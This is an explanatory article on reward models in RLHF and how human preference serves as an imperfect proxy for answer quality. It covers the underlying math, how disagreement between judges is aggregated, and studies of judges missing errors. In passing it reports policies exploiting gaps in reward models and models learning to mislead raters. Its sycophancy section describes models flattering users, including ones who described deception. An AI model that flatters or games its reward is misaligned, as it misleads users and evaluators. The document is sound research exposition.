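# The proxy problem in reward modelling: human preference as a stand-in for quality

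## What is a reward model trained to predict?

A reward model is a neural network that reads a prompt and one possible answer and returns a single number. Developers show people two answers to the same prompt, ask which they prefer, and train the network to predict those choices. They then adjust a language model, the system that writes the answers, so that its answers earn higher numbers. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and it did much to turn language models that only continued a text into assistants such as ChatGPT.

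### Why developers ask for comparisons

In reinforcement learning, a system makes an attempt, receives a numerical score, and shifts towards whatever scored highly. Video games come with a score, but most of what people want from a machine does not. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that has to scramble an egg. Nobody knows how to write "well scrambled" as a function of the robot's sensors, and a simple approximation often produces a robot that satisfies the formula without cooking the egg the way people want.

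Text poses the same difficulty. Summarisation researchers long relied on ROUGE, a formula that counts the words and phrases a summary shares with one written by a person. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) called it a rough proxy for summary quality. They had a language model write many summaries of the same text, scored them with either ROUGE or a reward model, and kept the one with the highest score. People judged the summaries chosen by the reward model to be better than those chosen by ROUGE.

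People can recognise a good answer, usually with much less effort than it takes to write one. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) found that people struggled to give consistent, fine-grained marks, while tests on synthetic tasks showed that comparing answers was almost as useful as marking them. Comparisons are also quick, but not quick enough for a person to judge every text during training. The paper's training runs used two million sampled texts, but its writing-style tasks needed only 5,000 human comparisons. The reward model learns from these comparisons so that it can score the sampled texts in place of a person.

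### The three steps

The version of RLHF that later work treats as standard comes from *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), the OpenAI paper that introduced InstructGPT. First, contractors wrote examples of good answers, and the researchers trained GPT-3, OpenAI's language model at the time, to imitate those answers.

The team then collected comparisons. The model produced between four and nine answers to each prompt, and a contractor ranked them. A single ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairwise comparisons. The team had about 40 contractors and used about 33,000 prompts for this step.

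In the second step, Ouyang and colleagues fitted the reward model. They copied the imitation-trained language model and replaced the copy's final layer, which normally outputs a probability for every possible next word, with one that outputs a single number. They then trained this network on the contractors' rankings.

In the third step they trained the policy, which is the language model seen as a probability distribution over answers to a prompt. The policy answers a prompt, the reward model scores the answer, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) changes the policy's weights slightly so that high-scoring answers become more likely. No person looks at these answers. Developers can repeat the steps, collecting new comparisons of the improved policy's answers and training a new reward model on them.

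Training language models on human preferences worked well. Contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

### From choices to scores

A choice between two answers is not a number, so step two needs a rule that connects the two. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It assumes that every answer y to a prompt x has a score r(x, y), and that the chance of a person preferring one answer to another depends only on the difference between their scores:

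$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Christiano and colleagues compared the scheme to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings gives an estimate of who will win.

Suppose a reward model gives answer A a score of 1.5 and answer B a score of 0.3. The difference is 1.2, and σ(1.2) is about 0.77, so the model's prediction is that 77 people in 100 would choose A. Training compares such predictions with what people did choose. If y_w is the answer that the person picked and y_l the one that the person rejected, the loss, the quantity that training makes as small as possible, is

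$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

where 𝔼 stands for the average over all the comparisons in the data. A person who picks A in the example adds a loss of 0.26. A person who picks B adds 1.46, and training responds by narrowing the gap between the scores. If 77 people out of 100 pick A, the two pulls balance and the gap stays where it is.

The gap therefore measures how reliably people choose A over B, which can differ from how much better A is. An answer that is slightly better in a way everybody notices gets a wider lead than one that is far better in a way few people notice, which may get no lead at all.

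The comparisons also do not determine the absolute level of the scores. Adding 10 to both scores in the example gives 11.5 and 10.3, but the difference is still 1.2 and the prediction is still 77%. The added amount can vary from prompt to prompt, so any function of the form r(x, y) + f(x) fits the comparisons exactly as well as r(x, y) does. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, also showed that such a shift does not change which policy is best in step three. It does matter when a score is read as a grade, because the zero point is a convention (Ouyang and colleagues set it so that the contractors' own written answers averaged zero), and a score of 1.5 on one prompt need not indicate a better answer than a score of 0.3 on another. Comparisons also cannot reveal that both answers were bad, because when both are false, the less obviously false one is still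 preferred.

Bradley-Terry is an assumption about how people choose, and some researchers doubt that it suits reward modelling. Sun, Shen and Ton (2025) noted in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment* that it remained unclear why a model built for matches between players should work for answers, when the data compare only a few of the possible pairs. Christiano and colleagues had already adjusted the model by assuming a 10% chance that a person's choice was random. They did so because real people make mistakes at a steady rate, whereas under the plain formula a person almost never picks the worse option once the gap is wide enough.

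### How training uses the score

If step three simply raised the score as far as it would go, the policy could drift towards strange text that happens to score well. Ziegler and colleagues expected incoherent writing from unrestrained training on a score for positive sentiment. The usual objective therefore has a second term:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

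Here π is the policy, π_ref is the model it started as, and D_KL is the KL divergence, which measures how far the policy has moved from π_ref. It is the average, over the policy's own answers, of the logarithm of how many times as likely each answer has become. The number β scales the penalty for moving. With β at 0.1, an answer that has become 20 times as likely loses 0.1 × ln 20, or about 0.3 points of reward. Stiennon and colleagues included the term to keep the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer, and to keep its answers similar to those the reward model was trained on, where the model's scores are most likely to be right.

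The objective has an exact solution, which Rafailov and colleagues set out:

$$\pi(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

If answers A and B start out equally likely and β is 1, the best policy produces A 3.3 times as often as B, which is the same 77-to-23 split as among the people who chose. With β at 0.1, the ratio is about 163,000 to 1. Real training only approximates this solution, but a modest majority among the judges can become a near-certainty in the policy, and a small mistake in the score grows in the same way. The penalty depends only on how far the policy moves, so it is the same for a move towards better answers as for an equally large move towards worse ones.

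Best-of-N sampling is a simpler way to use a reward model that doesn't change the policy's weights. The policy generates N answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the developer keeps the highest-scoring one. This takes more computation per answer. A lecture from McGill University lists OpenAI's WebGPT and Meta's Llama 2 among the systems that used it.

Rafailov and colleagues proposed direct preference optimisation, which does without a separate reward model. It uses the exact solution above to rewrite the loss in terms of the policy itself, so one round of training replaces steps two and three. The policy still learns from the same human comparisons, so any flaws in them still affect it.

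By 2026 developers no longer rely on preferences alone. The RLHF Book, Nathan Lambert's online textbook, describes RLHF as one part of a longer process that also includes imitation of good answers and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which come from a check such as a known answer or a unit test. Some developers add rubrics, written lists of criteria that an AI grader applies. Preferences are still part of training, however. xAI's *Grok 4.20 model card* (2026) mentions reinforcement learning on "human and synthetic reward signals", and Microsoft AI (2026) trained its MAI-Thinking-1 model on task-specific feedback along with signals of human preference and safety. Developers still use preferences because they cover more tasks. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) describes verifiable rewards as reliable but limited to outcomes that a machine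 can check, and preference-based reward models as broadly applicable. Rubric-based methods can also depend on preferences. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes a system that is trained on pairwise preferences to write rubrics and judge answers by them.

### Three quantities and two errors

In a 2023 machine-learning conference talk, *Proxy objectives in reinforcement learning from human feedback*, John Schulman described RLHF as "a chain of approximations, each of which can widen the gap" between what developers want and what they get. A proxy objective is something measurable that developers optimise because they cannot measure what they care about.

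Two links of the chain matter most here, and they connect three quantities. True quality, written R*, is how good an answer really is by the standard the developers care about, such as correctness or benefit to the user. Human judgement, R-human, is the rating or choice that a person gives under real conditions of time, knowledge and attention. The reward-model score, R-train, is the number that the network outputs and that training raises. The total error then splits in two:

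$$R^{\text{train}} - R^* \;=\; \underbrace{(R^{\text{human}} - R^*)}_{\text{judging error}} \;+\; \underbrace{(R^{\text{train}} - R^{\text{human}})}_{\text{modelling error}}$$

Because the level of the scores is arbitrary, the subtraction makes sense only between answers to the same prompt and on a common scale. The symbols R* and R-train follow *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). Rafailov and colleagues use r* differently, for the hidden score assumed to lie behind people's choices, which corresponds to R-human here.

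Ziegler and colleagues ran into both errors in their early work on summaries. Their policy learned to copy whole sentences from the source text, and the contractors preferred the results even to summaries written by people. The researchers suspected that some contractors used copying as a quick test of accuracy. Stiennon and colleagues, several of whom had worked on the earlier project, later wrote that such summaries had been high-quality according to the contractors but fairly low-quality according to the researchers. If the researchers' standard counts as R*, that is judging error. Modelling error appeared when Ziegler and colleagues compared two policies. One was trained with a reward model that had learned only from the original model's summaries, and the other with a reward model that received fresh human comparisons as the policy changed. Contractors preferred the second policy 71%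 of the time, so the first reward model's scores had matched their preferences less well.

The loss measures only modelling error. Its formula contains a prompt, two answers, a record of which one a person picked, and the network's scores, but not R*. If people reliably prefer a confident falsehood to a hesitant truth, the network with the lowest loss will score the falsehood higher, and more comparisons from the same people will make that result more certain. Christiano and colleagues' allowance for random responses does not correct this, because a shared preference for the wrong answer is not random.

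The usual test of a reward model also measures agreement with human choices rather than the quality of responses. Ouyang and colleagues reported that their model correctly predicted 72.4% of choices by contractors whose choices were in the training data and 69.6% by contractors whose choices were not. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) points out that RLHF implicitly assumes that an ideal reward function governs the feedback people give. Under that assumption, errors in people's judgement are only noise, so predicting their choices looks like a sufficient test.

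Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) wrote in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the reward model learns from "human approval as opposed to a ground-truth human desirability rating", and that a policy can exploit the difference between what is good and what people rate as good. They classed this as a fundamental limitation of RLHF, meaning that overcoming it would require a method other than RLHF.

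## How does quality differ from what people prefer?

People can be wrong about the quality of an answer only if it has a true quality. What that quality could be depends on what people mean when they choose one answer over another, and they can mean different things by the same choice.

### What a label can express

A contractor has three minutes to compare two explanations of a tax rule, and she picks the longer one. She may have liked it because it was pleasant to read, or she may have judged it better by a standard such as accuracy, whether or not she liked it. Her considered preference is the answer she would pick after looking up the rule and thinking it over, which might differ from the one she picked in three minutes. The record of the comparison would be the same whether she liked the longer answer, judged it more accurate, or would still pick it after checking the rule.

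Economists have often tried to do without these distinctions. *Rationality, Behavioural Economics and Amartya Sen* explains that classical theories started from a person's preferences and derived choices from them, while revealed preference theory starts from choices and treats a preference ordering as a formal description of them. Amartya Sen rejected equating choice with preference in *Behaviour and the Concept of Preference* (1973). In *Internal Consistency of Choice* (1993), he argued that nobody can tell whether a set of choices is consistent without referring to something outside them, such as the person's objectives, values or norms. For example, a contractor who prefers the long explanation on Monday and the short one on Tuesday may look inconsistent, but the choices make sense if a beginner asked on Monday and an accountant on Tuesday.

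Developers usually ask contractors to judge answers by a standard, such as how well an answer follows the instructions. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) points out that such questions concern "goodness-of-a-kind", rather than what the contractor would like for herself or what is good overall. The paper therefore treats the labels as data from which a machine can learn a standard, and calls the usual description of RLHF, as a way of matching human preferences, misconceived. On this reading, a contractor can be wrong about whether an answer meets the standard, just as she can be wrong about a date.

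What is good for the user is a separate matter again, since people can like an answer that harms them. Some philosophers define a person's welfare as the satisfaction of her preferences, but few of them mean whatever she happens to want. In *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, Fumagalli (2025) distinguishes actual preferences from informed ones, which people can form with accurate information and careful judgement, and from ideal ones, which they would have with complete information and unlimited cognitive abilities. He defends defining welfare by informed preferences. He also describes a more modest view, that preferences are only evidence of welfare, and good evidence when people are seeking their own benefit and judge it well. Even then, a preference is evidence about the welfare of the person who holds it, and the contractor who rates an answer is rarely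 the person who asked the question.

### A proof, a poem and a piece of advice

Suppose a model writes two proofs of the same theorem. One reads smoothly but divides by a quantity that can be zero, and the other is clumsy but correct. The standard R* here is, above all, validity. A contractor with ten minutes may well choose the smooth proof. She would change her mind if she saw the error, so her considered preference agrees with R*. A mathematician with enough time can tell which proof is valid, and so can anyone with a proof checker, a program that verifies each step, once someone has translated the proofs into formal language. The developers still have to decide whether validity is all they care about, because a student might learn more from a flawed proof with the right idea than from a correct one that she cannot follow.

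*On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, Lambert's lecture accompanying the RLHF Book, includes two short poems that Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o wrote about an optimistic goldfish. One is in regular rhyming couplets, while the other rhymes occasionally and mentions the fish's three-second memory. R* could be how much the reader enjoys the poem, what she thinks of it on a second reading, or its merit by some literary standard. The reader is the authority on her own enjoyment. Experienced critics have some claim to judge merit, but they disagree with each other and have nothing like a proof checker to settle their disagreements.

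Suppose a man writes that he is about to put his savings into a café and asks whether the plan sounds good, hoping for a yes. One answer praises his courage, and the other points out that his figures leave out the rent for the months before opening. He will probably like the praise more. R* could be how well his life goes after each answer, but he will live through only one of the two outcomes, so nobody can compare them. R* could instead be based on which answer he would want if he knew about the rent. He is the best judge of that, but only after he learns about the rent, which the first answer doesn't mention.

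R* could also be the answer that a good adviser would give. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues favour this kind of standard for general-purpose assistants. They say a good assistant doesn't assume it knows a person's values for certain, helps him make an informed choice but leaves hard choices to him, and may put his values ahead of his immediate request. Other people can judge an answer by this standard if they agree on what it requires. The standard can sometimes favour the welcome answer. If the man had signed a lease he couldn't cancel and was lying awake over it, a good adviser might reassure him.

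In the advice case, the answers can also change what the man prefers. After a year of praise for every plan, he may sincerely prefer praise. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that people partly form their preferences through interaction with a system, so a measure of satisfied preferences cannot distinguish a system that respects people from one that has shaped what they want.

### Is there anything to get wrong about a poem?

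Lambert says developers use preferences "when there is no right answer". Someone could conclude that human judgment introduces no proxy problem in matters of taste. If a good poem is just a poem that people prefer, R* and R-human are the same, so the judging error is zero by definition and only the reward model can be wrong.

This is correct for pure enjoyment, since a reader who enjoys the couplets more isn't making a mistake. But the contractor's enjoyment is a proxy for the user's. A contractor who is a retired teacher may love a poem that bores the teenager who asked for it, so the training data can be misleading even if neither of them is wrong.

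Taste can also be better or worse informed. A reader who learns that half of the couplets are stock phrases may come to think less of them, and she would probably trust her second opinion over her first. In *Preferences, Comparative Evaluations, and Reasons*, Hausman (2012) distinguishes comparisons of enjoyment from comparative evaluations, in which a person judges one thing better than another. Judging something on everything she considers relevant takes more thought than reporting enjoyment, and leaves more room for mistakes. Not every change of taste is an improvement, though, since a contractor who has stopped liking rhyme after eight hours of labelling poems may only be tired.

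Factual accuracy matters more in most answers than it does in a comic poem. The myth that goldfish have a three-second memory hardly matters in such a poem, but it would be an error in a reply to a child with a new pet. In an explanation of a tax rule, the tone is a matter of taste, but the tax rate can be wrong. A contractor comparing two explanations gives a single verdict that covers both tone and accuracy. If she picks the friendlier one and it has the wrong rate, her choice counts in favour of that rate when the reward model is trained.

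### Can one number represent what a person wants?

The usual justification for putting all this into a single number is a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s. It concerns preferences between gambles, such as a 30% chance of one outcome and a 70% chance of another, and it rests on four assumptions:

- Completeness: the person can rank any two gambles, if only as equally good.
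- Transitivity: if she prefers A to B and B to C, she prefers A to C.
- Continuity: her preferences vary continuously with the probabilities, without sudden jumps.
- Independence: her preference between two gambles stays the same when both acquire the same chance of some third outcome.

A person who satisfies all four chooses as if she had a utility function u and always preferred the gamble with the higher average utility:

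$$p \succ q \iff \sum_y p(y)\,u(y) > \sum_y q(y)\,u(y)$$

RLHF treats the reward-model score as a utility that can be averaged, because it trains the policy to raise its average score. Ignoring the KL penalty, a policy that scores 3 on half of its answers and −1 on the other half counts as equally good as one that always scores 1. Many people asking for medical advice would prefer the policy that always scores 1. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem would justify treating the two as equal if the scores came from people's choices between gambles, but contractors compare single answers.

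Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023) argued in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* that the labelling process also makes the assumptions about preferences less likely to hold. How an interface displays the options influences which one people prefer. Preferences can drift while a person labels many examples in a row, although training treats the labels as independent. Some interfaces make people choose between options even when they may not prefer either. An early Anthropic interface, shown in Lambert's lecture, used an eight-point scale with no option for a tie. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe "preferential gaps", in which a person neither prefers one option nor considers the two equally good. Their example is a choice between a democratic country with a severe risk of poverty and a materially secure one without political freedom.

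Intransitivity can arise just because answers have several dimensions. Suppose a contractor picks whichever answer is better on at least two of three criteria, and ranks three answers like this:

| | Accuracy | Clarity | Brevity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 1st | 2nd | 3rd |
| Answer B | 2nd | 3rd | 1st |
| Answer C | 3rd | 1st | 2nd |

A rater may pick A over B for accuracy and clarity, B over C for accuracy and brevity, and C over A for clarity and brevity. No set of scores can reproduce these choices, because they form a cycle. If each pair comes up equally often, the Bradley-Terry loss is lowest when all three scores are equal. The reward model then gives each choice a probability of one half, as if the rater had picked at random, even though she had firm reasons every time.

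Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude more broadly from such problems that a ranking is a poor guide to what people would endorse in a new situation, because people construct their preferences from values and reasons, and a ranking leaves out the reasons. The researchers propose that developers aim instead at standards suited to a system's role, which the people affected would negotiate. They accept a single score for narrow tasks such as maths homework or buying groceries, where people willingly trade one value against another.

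Defenders of preferences have replies, though they were writing about economics and welfare rather than AI. Hausman holds that preferences in economics mostly are, and should be, total comparative evaluations, which take into account everything the person considers relevant. If so, a ranking isn't flawed just because it combines several dimensions. Fumagalli argues that information and consistency come in degrees, and that satisfying partly inconsistent, incompletely informed preferences can still make a person better off. His critics object that nobody can say which preferences count as informed without making their own value judgements.

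None of these defences covers a choice that a contractor makes in three minutes without checking the facts. Standards do not remove judging error either, because the person deciding whether an answer meets them can still be fooled. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues agree with defenders of the evidential view of welfare that a recorded preference is evidence about something else, and that the strength of that evidence depends on who gave the preference and what they knew.

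### What a score means when judges disagree

Developers pool comparisons from many people, so the score also has to settle disagreements between them. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, worked out how it does so. They use the term hidden context for anything that affects a person's choice but that the reward model does not receive as input, such as who the person is or which instructions she had. They proved that with unlimited data, and with every pair of answers equally likely to come up, standard preference learning ranks answers by a voting rule called the Borda count:

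$$\mathrm{BC}(a) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|}\sum_{b \in \mathcal{A}} P(a \succ b)$$

Here 𝒜 is the set of answers, and the formula gives the average chance that people choose answer a over an answer from the set, counting a against itself as one half. The reason is that, when the loss is at its minimum, each answer's total wins predicted by the scores equal its actual total wins, so an answer with more total wins must have a higher score.

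The paper's example has three options. Option A has a value of 10 for 60% of people and 0 for the rest, B has a value of 3 for 90% and 1 for the rest, and C has a value of 2 for everyone. Each person chooses whichever option is worth more to them.

| | Average worth | Chosen over A | Chosen over B | Chosen over C | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | – | 60% | 60% | 0.57 |
| B | 2.8 | 40% | – | 90% | 0.60 |
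| C | 2 | 40% | 10% | – | 0.33 |

A is worth the most on average and beats both B and C, but B gets the highest score because it beats C so often. Fitting the Bradley-Terry loss to these percentages gives scores of about 1.17 for B, 1.03 for A and 0 for C. The reward model would predict that 54% of people choose B over A, but 60% actually choose A. Without C in the data, A scores higher than B, so the order of two answers can depend on which other answers the contractors compared.

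Comparisons also don't record how much each person gains or loses. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American grant for low-income students. If reading about it is 1 point worse for 80% of users and 20 points better for the other 20%, the average gain is 3.2 points. But 80% of users prefer answers without the information, so the chatbot is trained to leave it out.

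No method could recover an answer's average worth from comparisons alone. An answer is worth having on average if half of the users gain 3 from it and half lose 1, but not if half gain 1 and half lose 3. Users split 50–50 in both cases, so the comparison data are identical. The ranking does match average worth when the hidden context acts like random noise that is equally strong for every answer. Developers roughly assume this when they treat disagreement as error.

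Average worth may not be the right target either, because it gives the most influence to people with the most extreme preferences. Siththaranjan and colleagues concede that this could be dangerous. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that developers might choose annotators for judgements of harm from the groups most directly affected, partly because those people tend to know more about the effects.

In the proof case too, contractors can disagree because some know more than others. If one in five finds the division by zero, the other four outvote her, and the loss does not distinguish her objection from an unusual taste in poems.

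As a remedy, Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a reward model that outputs a range of possible scores for each answer. They tested it on Anthropic's data, in which some contractors had compared answers for helpfulness and others for harmlessness, without telling the model which comparisons were which. An ordinary reward model trained on the mixture preferred the harmful answer on 25% of jailbreak prompts, which are requests worded to get around a model's safety training. One version of the new model preferred it on 32% when the researchers used its average score, but on only 13% when they used the low end of its range. Its accuracy on helpfulness was 66%, against 68% for the ordinary model. A wide range of scores could also flag the smooth proof for a closer look, though someone would still have to find out which contractor was right.

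## Where do human judges go wrong, and how often?

To measure how often judges choose the worse answer, researchers need a standard that doesn't come from those judges. Some plant a flaw in an answer and count how many judges find it. Others check the answers more carefully than the judges did. When a user's claim is false, researchers can count how many judges prefer the answer that agrees with it.

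### Missed errors

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, measured how often people found flaws planted in summaries. Each summary covered one aspect of a passage, such as a story's setting, and the passages were roughly 1,500 to 3,000 words long. OpenAI's contractors wrote some of the summaries to be clearly wrong in a way that would take a reader a long time to notice, and recorded the flaw. Other contractors, with no time limit, then listed every fault they could find. The researchers told them to take long enough to cover all possible criticisms at least 90% of the time. These contractors found the planted flaw in 27% of cases, with a standard error of five points.

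Casper and colleagues say that evaluators in the study missed over half of the critical errors. The 27% figure is for flaws that someone designed to escape notice, so people probably miss fewer ordinary mistakes. The study measured this less directly for summaries written by a language model. Contractors working alone found something to criticise in 54% of these summaries and gave an average mark of 5.6 out of 7. Contractors who could also read criticisms suggested by an AI model found fault with 78% and gave an average of 4.9. The suggestions don't seem to have led to more bad objections, since the writers of the misleading summaries accepted 71% of the criticisms made with help and 73% of those made without it. Contractors working alone therefore seem to have passed about three in ten of the summaries with errors or omissions, although the largest increase was in minor faults.

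Saunders and colleagues did not consider this a hard task, since it took people ten minutes at most. They also found that contractors criticised larger models' summaries less often, and that AI critics had more trouble pointing out the faults that remained. Better models make fewer mistakes, but those mistakes can be harder to spot. Code may be harder to judge than summaries, and Casper and colleagues cite a 2022 study in which people missed security vulnerabilities that AI coding assistants had introduced.

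### Confident wording

People also notice fewer mistakes when an answer sounds confident. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had five language models write news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. A hidden instruction told the model to respond either authoritatively, as if it knew the subject very well, or cautiously, as if it were unfamiliar with it. Crowdworkers, all native English speakers with perfect approval ratings from earlier jobs, were told to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. They marked whether each answer contained a factual error and whether it misrepresented anything in the request, such as the article it was supposed to summarise. The three researchers then checked a sample of 300 answers for each type of error.

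| Tone of the answers | Factual errors, crowdworkers | Factual errors, researchers | Misrepresentations, crowdworkers | Misrepresentations, researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 8.5% | 14.6% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% | 5.0% | 15.2% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 2.6% | 19.3% |

The researchers found the most errors in the assertive answers, where the crowdworkers found the fewest. The crowdworkers trusted the cautious answers least, although the researchers found few errors in them. Cautious answers tended to be shorter and so made fewer claims that could be wrong, which may explain the researchers' low count.

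The researchers' sample covered five kinds of instruction, two of them about the complexity of the language, so each percentage rests on about 60 answers and could easily be several points off. They also concede that they were not strictly unbiased. Their ordering of the three tones is therefore less certain than the gap between their counts and the crowdworkers', which is too large for either problem to easily explain. The models were much weaker than those of 2026, so the error rates are out of date, but better models do not remove readers' tendency to trust a confident tone.

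In a separate experiment, one group of crowdworkers checked answers for ten types of error while another group rated the same answers overall from 1 to 5. Refusing to answer lowered the score the most. Factual errors and misrepresentations lowered it much less, either because the raters missed them or because they did not mind. Scores rose with assertiveness (a correlation of 0.68), though part of that could be because good answers tend to sound more confident.

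Asking about accuracy separately doesn't fully solve the problem. As an attention check, Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed crowdworkers an answer to a different prompt. The crowdworkers rightly marked it as irrelevant, but they were also more likely to mark it as factually wrong, even though being off topic doesn't make a statement false. The researchers suspect that people quickly form an impression of the whole answer, which then influences how they judge each detail.

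### Length and layout

Hosking and colleagues found that people rated longer answers higher, until the answers became repetitive. This is less clearly a mistake than trusting a confident falsehood, because a longer answer may explain more, and a numbered list can make a recipe easier to follow.

Chatbot Arena, a public website that ranks language models, has tried to separate the effect of style. Visitors type a prompt, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for one. The site's ranking uses the Bradley-Terry model, with one score for each language model instead of one for each answer. In August 2024 its researchers added measures of style to the formula:

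$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma\big(s_A - s_B + \gamma \cdot (z_A - z_B)\big)$$

Here s is a model's score, and z describes the style of its answer, measured by length and the use of headings, lists and bold type. The votes determine both the scores and γ, the weights on the style measures. If visitors tend to vote for the longer answer whichever model wrote it, γ accounts for that tendency, and the scores rank the models as if their answers had been equally long. Of the style measures, length had the largest effect. Some models changed rank, with GPT-4o mini falling and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rising.

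The adjustment shows how closely votes follow style, but it cannot show how many of those votes were wrong, because the votes are its only standard. For example, a proof that includes every step will be longer than one that skips the hard part, and the adjustment would count some of the credit the complete proof earns as a preference for length.

### Agreement with the user

Sycophancy means telling users what they want to hear when it is not accurate or warranted. Agreeing with a user who is right is not sycophantic, so a study can't show that people prefer sycophancy just by showing that they like agreement.

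Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, examined 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's data on helpfulness. They had GPT-4 compare each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness, empathy and agreement with the user's beliefs. They fitted a logistic regression, a formula that gives each feature a weight, to predict which answer the person had chosen. It correctly predicted 71.3% of the choices held back for testing, nearly as accurate as a reward model with 52 billion parameters trained on the same data.

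No single feature changed the chance of an answer being chosen by more than about 6%. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, though not always the top one. Truthful answers were also more likely to be chosen. These two preferences conflict only when the user is wrong.

The regression did not separate agreement with correct users from agreement with mistaken ones. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) re-examined the Anthropic data and two other collections, Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment, using an AI grader that considered whether the user's claim was valid. The preferred answers were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common, and the biggest differences often came where agreement was appropriate. Some of the preference that Sharma and colleagues detected may therefore have come from people correctly choosing answers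 that agreed with a correct user.

Sharma and colleagues also collected 266 misconceptions and wrote prompts in which a user stated one and asked for a comment. They paired an answer that corrected the user and explained why with one that agreed. To make the agreeing answer as persuasive as they could, they generated 4,096 versions and kept the one that a reward model scored highest. Five crowdworkers judged each pair without access to the internet. They usually preferred the correction, but less reliably for the harder misconceptions, those that Anthropic's Claude 2 rated as more likely to be true. The crowdworkers were not the users who held the false beliefs, so they had no particular reason to want the model to agree, and persuasive writing explains their mistakes better than a liking for flattery does.

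People who ask about their own behaviour have more reason to want agreement. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng et al., Science, 2026) compared models' replies to such people with replies from other humans. Leading models affirmed users' actions 50% more than people did, according to *When the market asks no price*, and did so even when the user described manipulation or deception. In one case reported by The Decoder, someone asked whether it had been all right to hang their rubbish on a tree in a park that had no bins. The top-voted reply on Reddit explained that the park had no bins because visitors were supposed to take their rubbish home. GPT-4o called the person's intention to clean up "commendable" and said it was unfortunate that the park had not provided bins.

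Human replies are an imperfect standard, since strangers on Reddit may be harsher than a good adviser. One result from another test, the ELEPHANT benchmark, doesn't depend on a comparison with human replies. *When the market asks no price* reports that models affirmed both sides of a moral conflict in 48% of cases. In many disputes the two people can't both be right, so a model that affirms both has given at least one of them the wrong answer.

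Cheng and colleagues also ran three experiments on how sycophantic replies affect readers. A single sycophantic reply made people less willing to apologise. According to *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI*, people also became less ready to take responsibility and repair a conflict, yet trusted the sycophantic model more and preferred it. If R* is the answer a good adviser would give, these users preferred the worse answer, and training on their ratings would have rewarded it.

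In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Schwardmann (2026) found that participants did not prefer a more sycophantic AI. The experiment gave 1,500 people AI advice on decisions in 30 settings from economics and the social sciences. The AI was measurably sycophantic, using flattering language and giving more reasons for the choice the person already leaned towards. Its advice still moved people away from their first leaning on average, which most of the experts surveyed beforehand had not expected, but making the AI more sycophantic weakened this effect.

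The difference in subject may explain part of the disagreement. A person who wants help with a decision has reason to value information, while a person who has just quarrelled with a friend may want to hear that the friend was at fault. Ordinary preference data contain both kinds of request. *From Preference Data to Personalization* describes another study by Cheng and colleagues, which found that preferred answers in four datasets were only slightly more sycophantic than rejected ones.

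Models may learn sycophancy from supervised fine-tuning data, the example answers they imitate before RLHF, as well as from preference labels. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) measured how strongly examples from both kinds of data aligned with a pattern of activity inside a model that corresponds to sycophancy. Both leaned towards sycophancy to a similar degree, and only OLMo 3's preference data scored higher than its fine-tuning data. A model could therefore still become sycophantic even if developers removed every sycophantic choice from the preference data.

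### Random errors and shared errors

The simplest check on human judgement is to give two people the same pair of answers and see whether they agree. If both chose at random, they would agree half the time. Ouyang and colleagues found that the contractors who labelled InstructGPT's training data agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, and a second group, who had labelled none of it, agreed 77.3%. In the earlier summarisation project by Stiennon and colleagues, the researchers agreed with each other on 73% of comparisons.

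Later studies report similar rates of agreement. Annotators for *How Far Can Camels Go?* (2023) agreed 72% of the time, counting half a point when only one of them called a tie. In *HREF* (2024), agreement ranged from about 60% to 74% depending on the task type, although every annotator had first passed a test with easily distinguishable answers. The student annotators for *RMB* (2024) agreed on 70% of comparisons for helpfulness and 86% for harmlessness.

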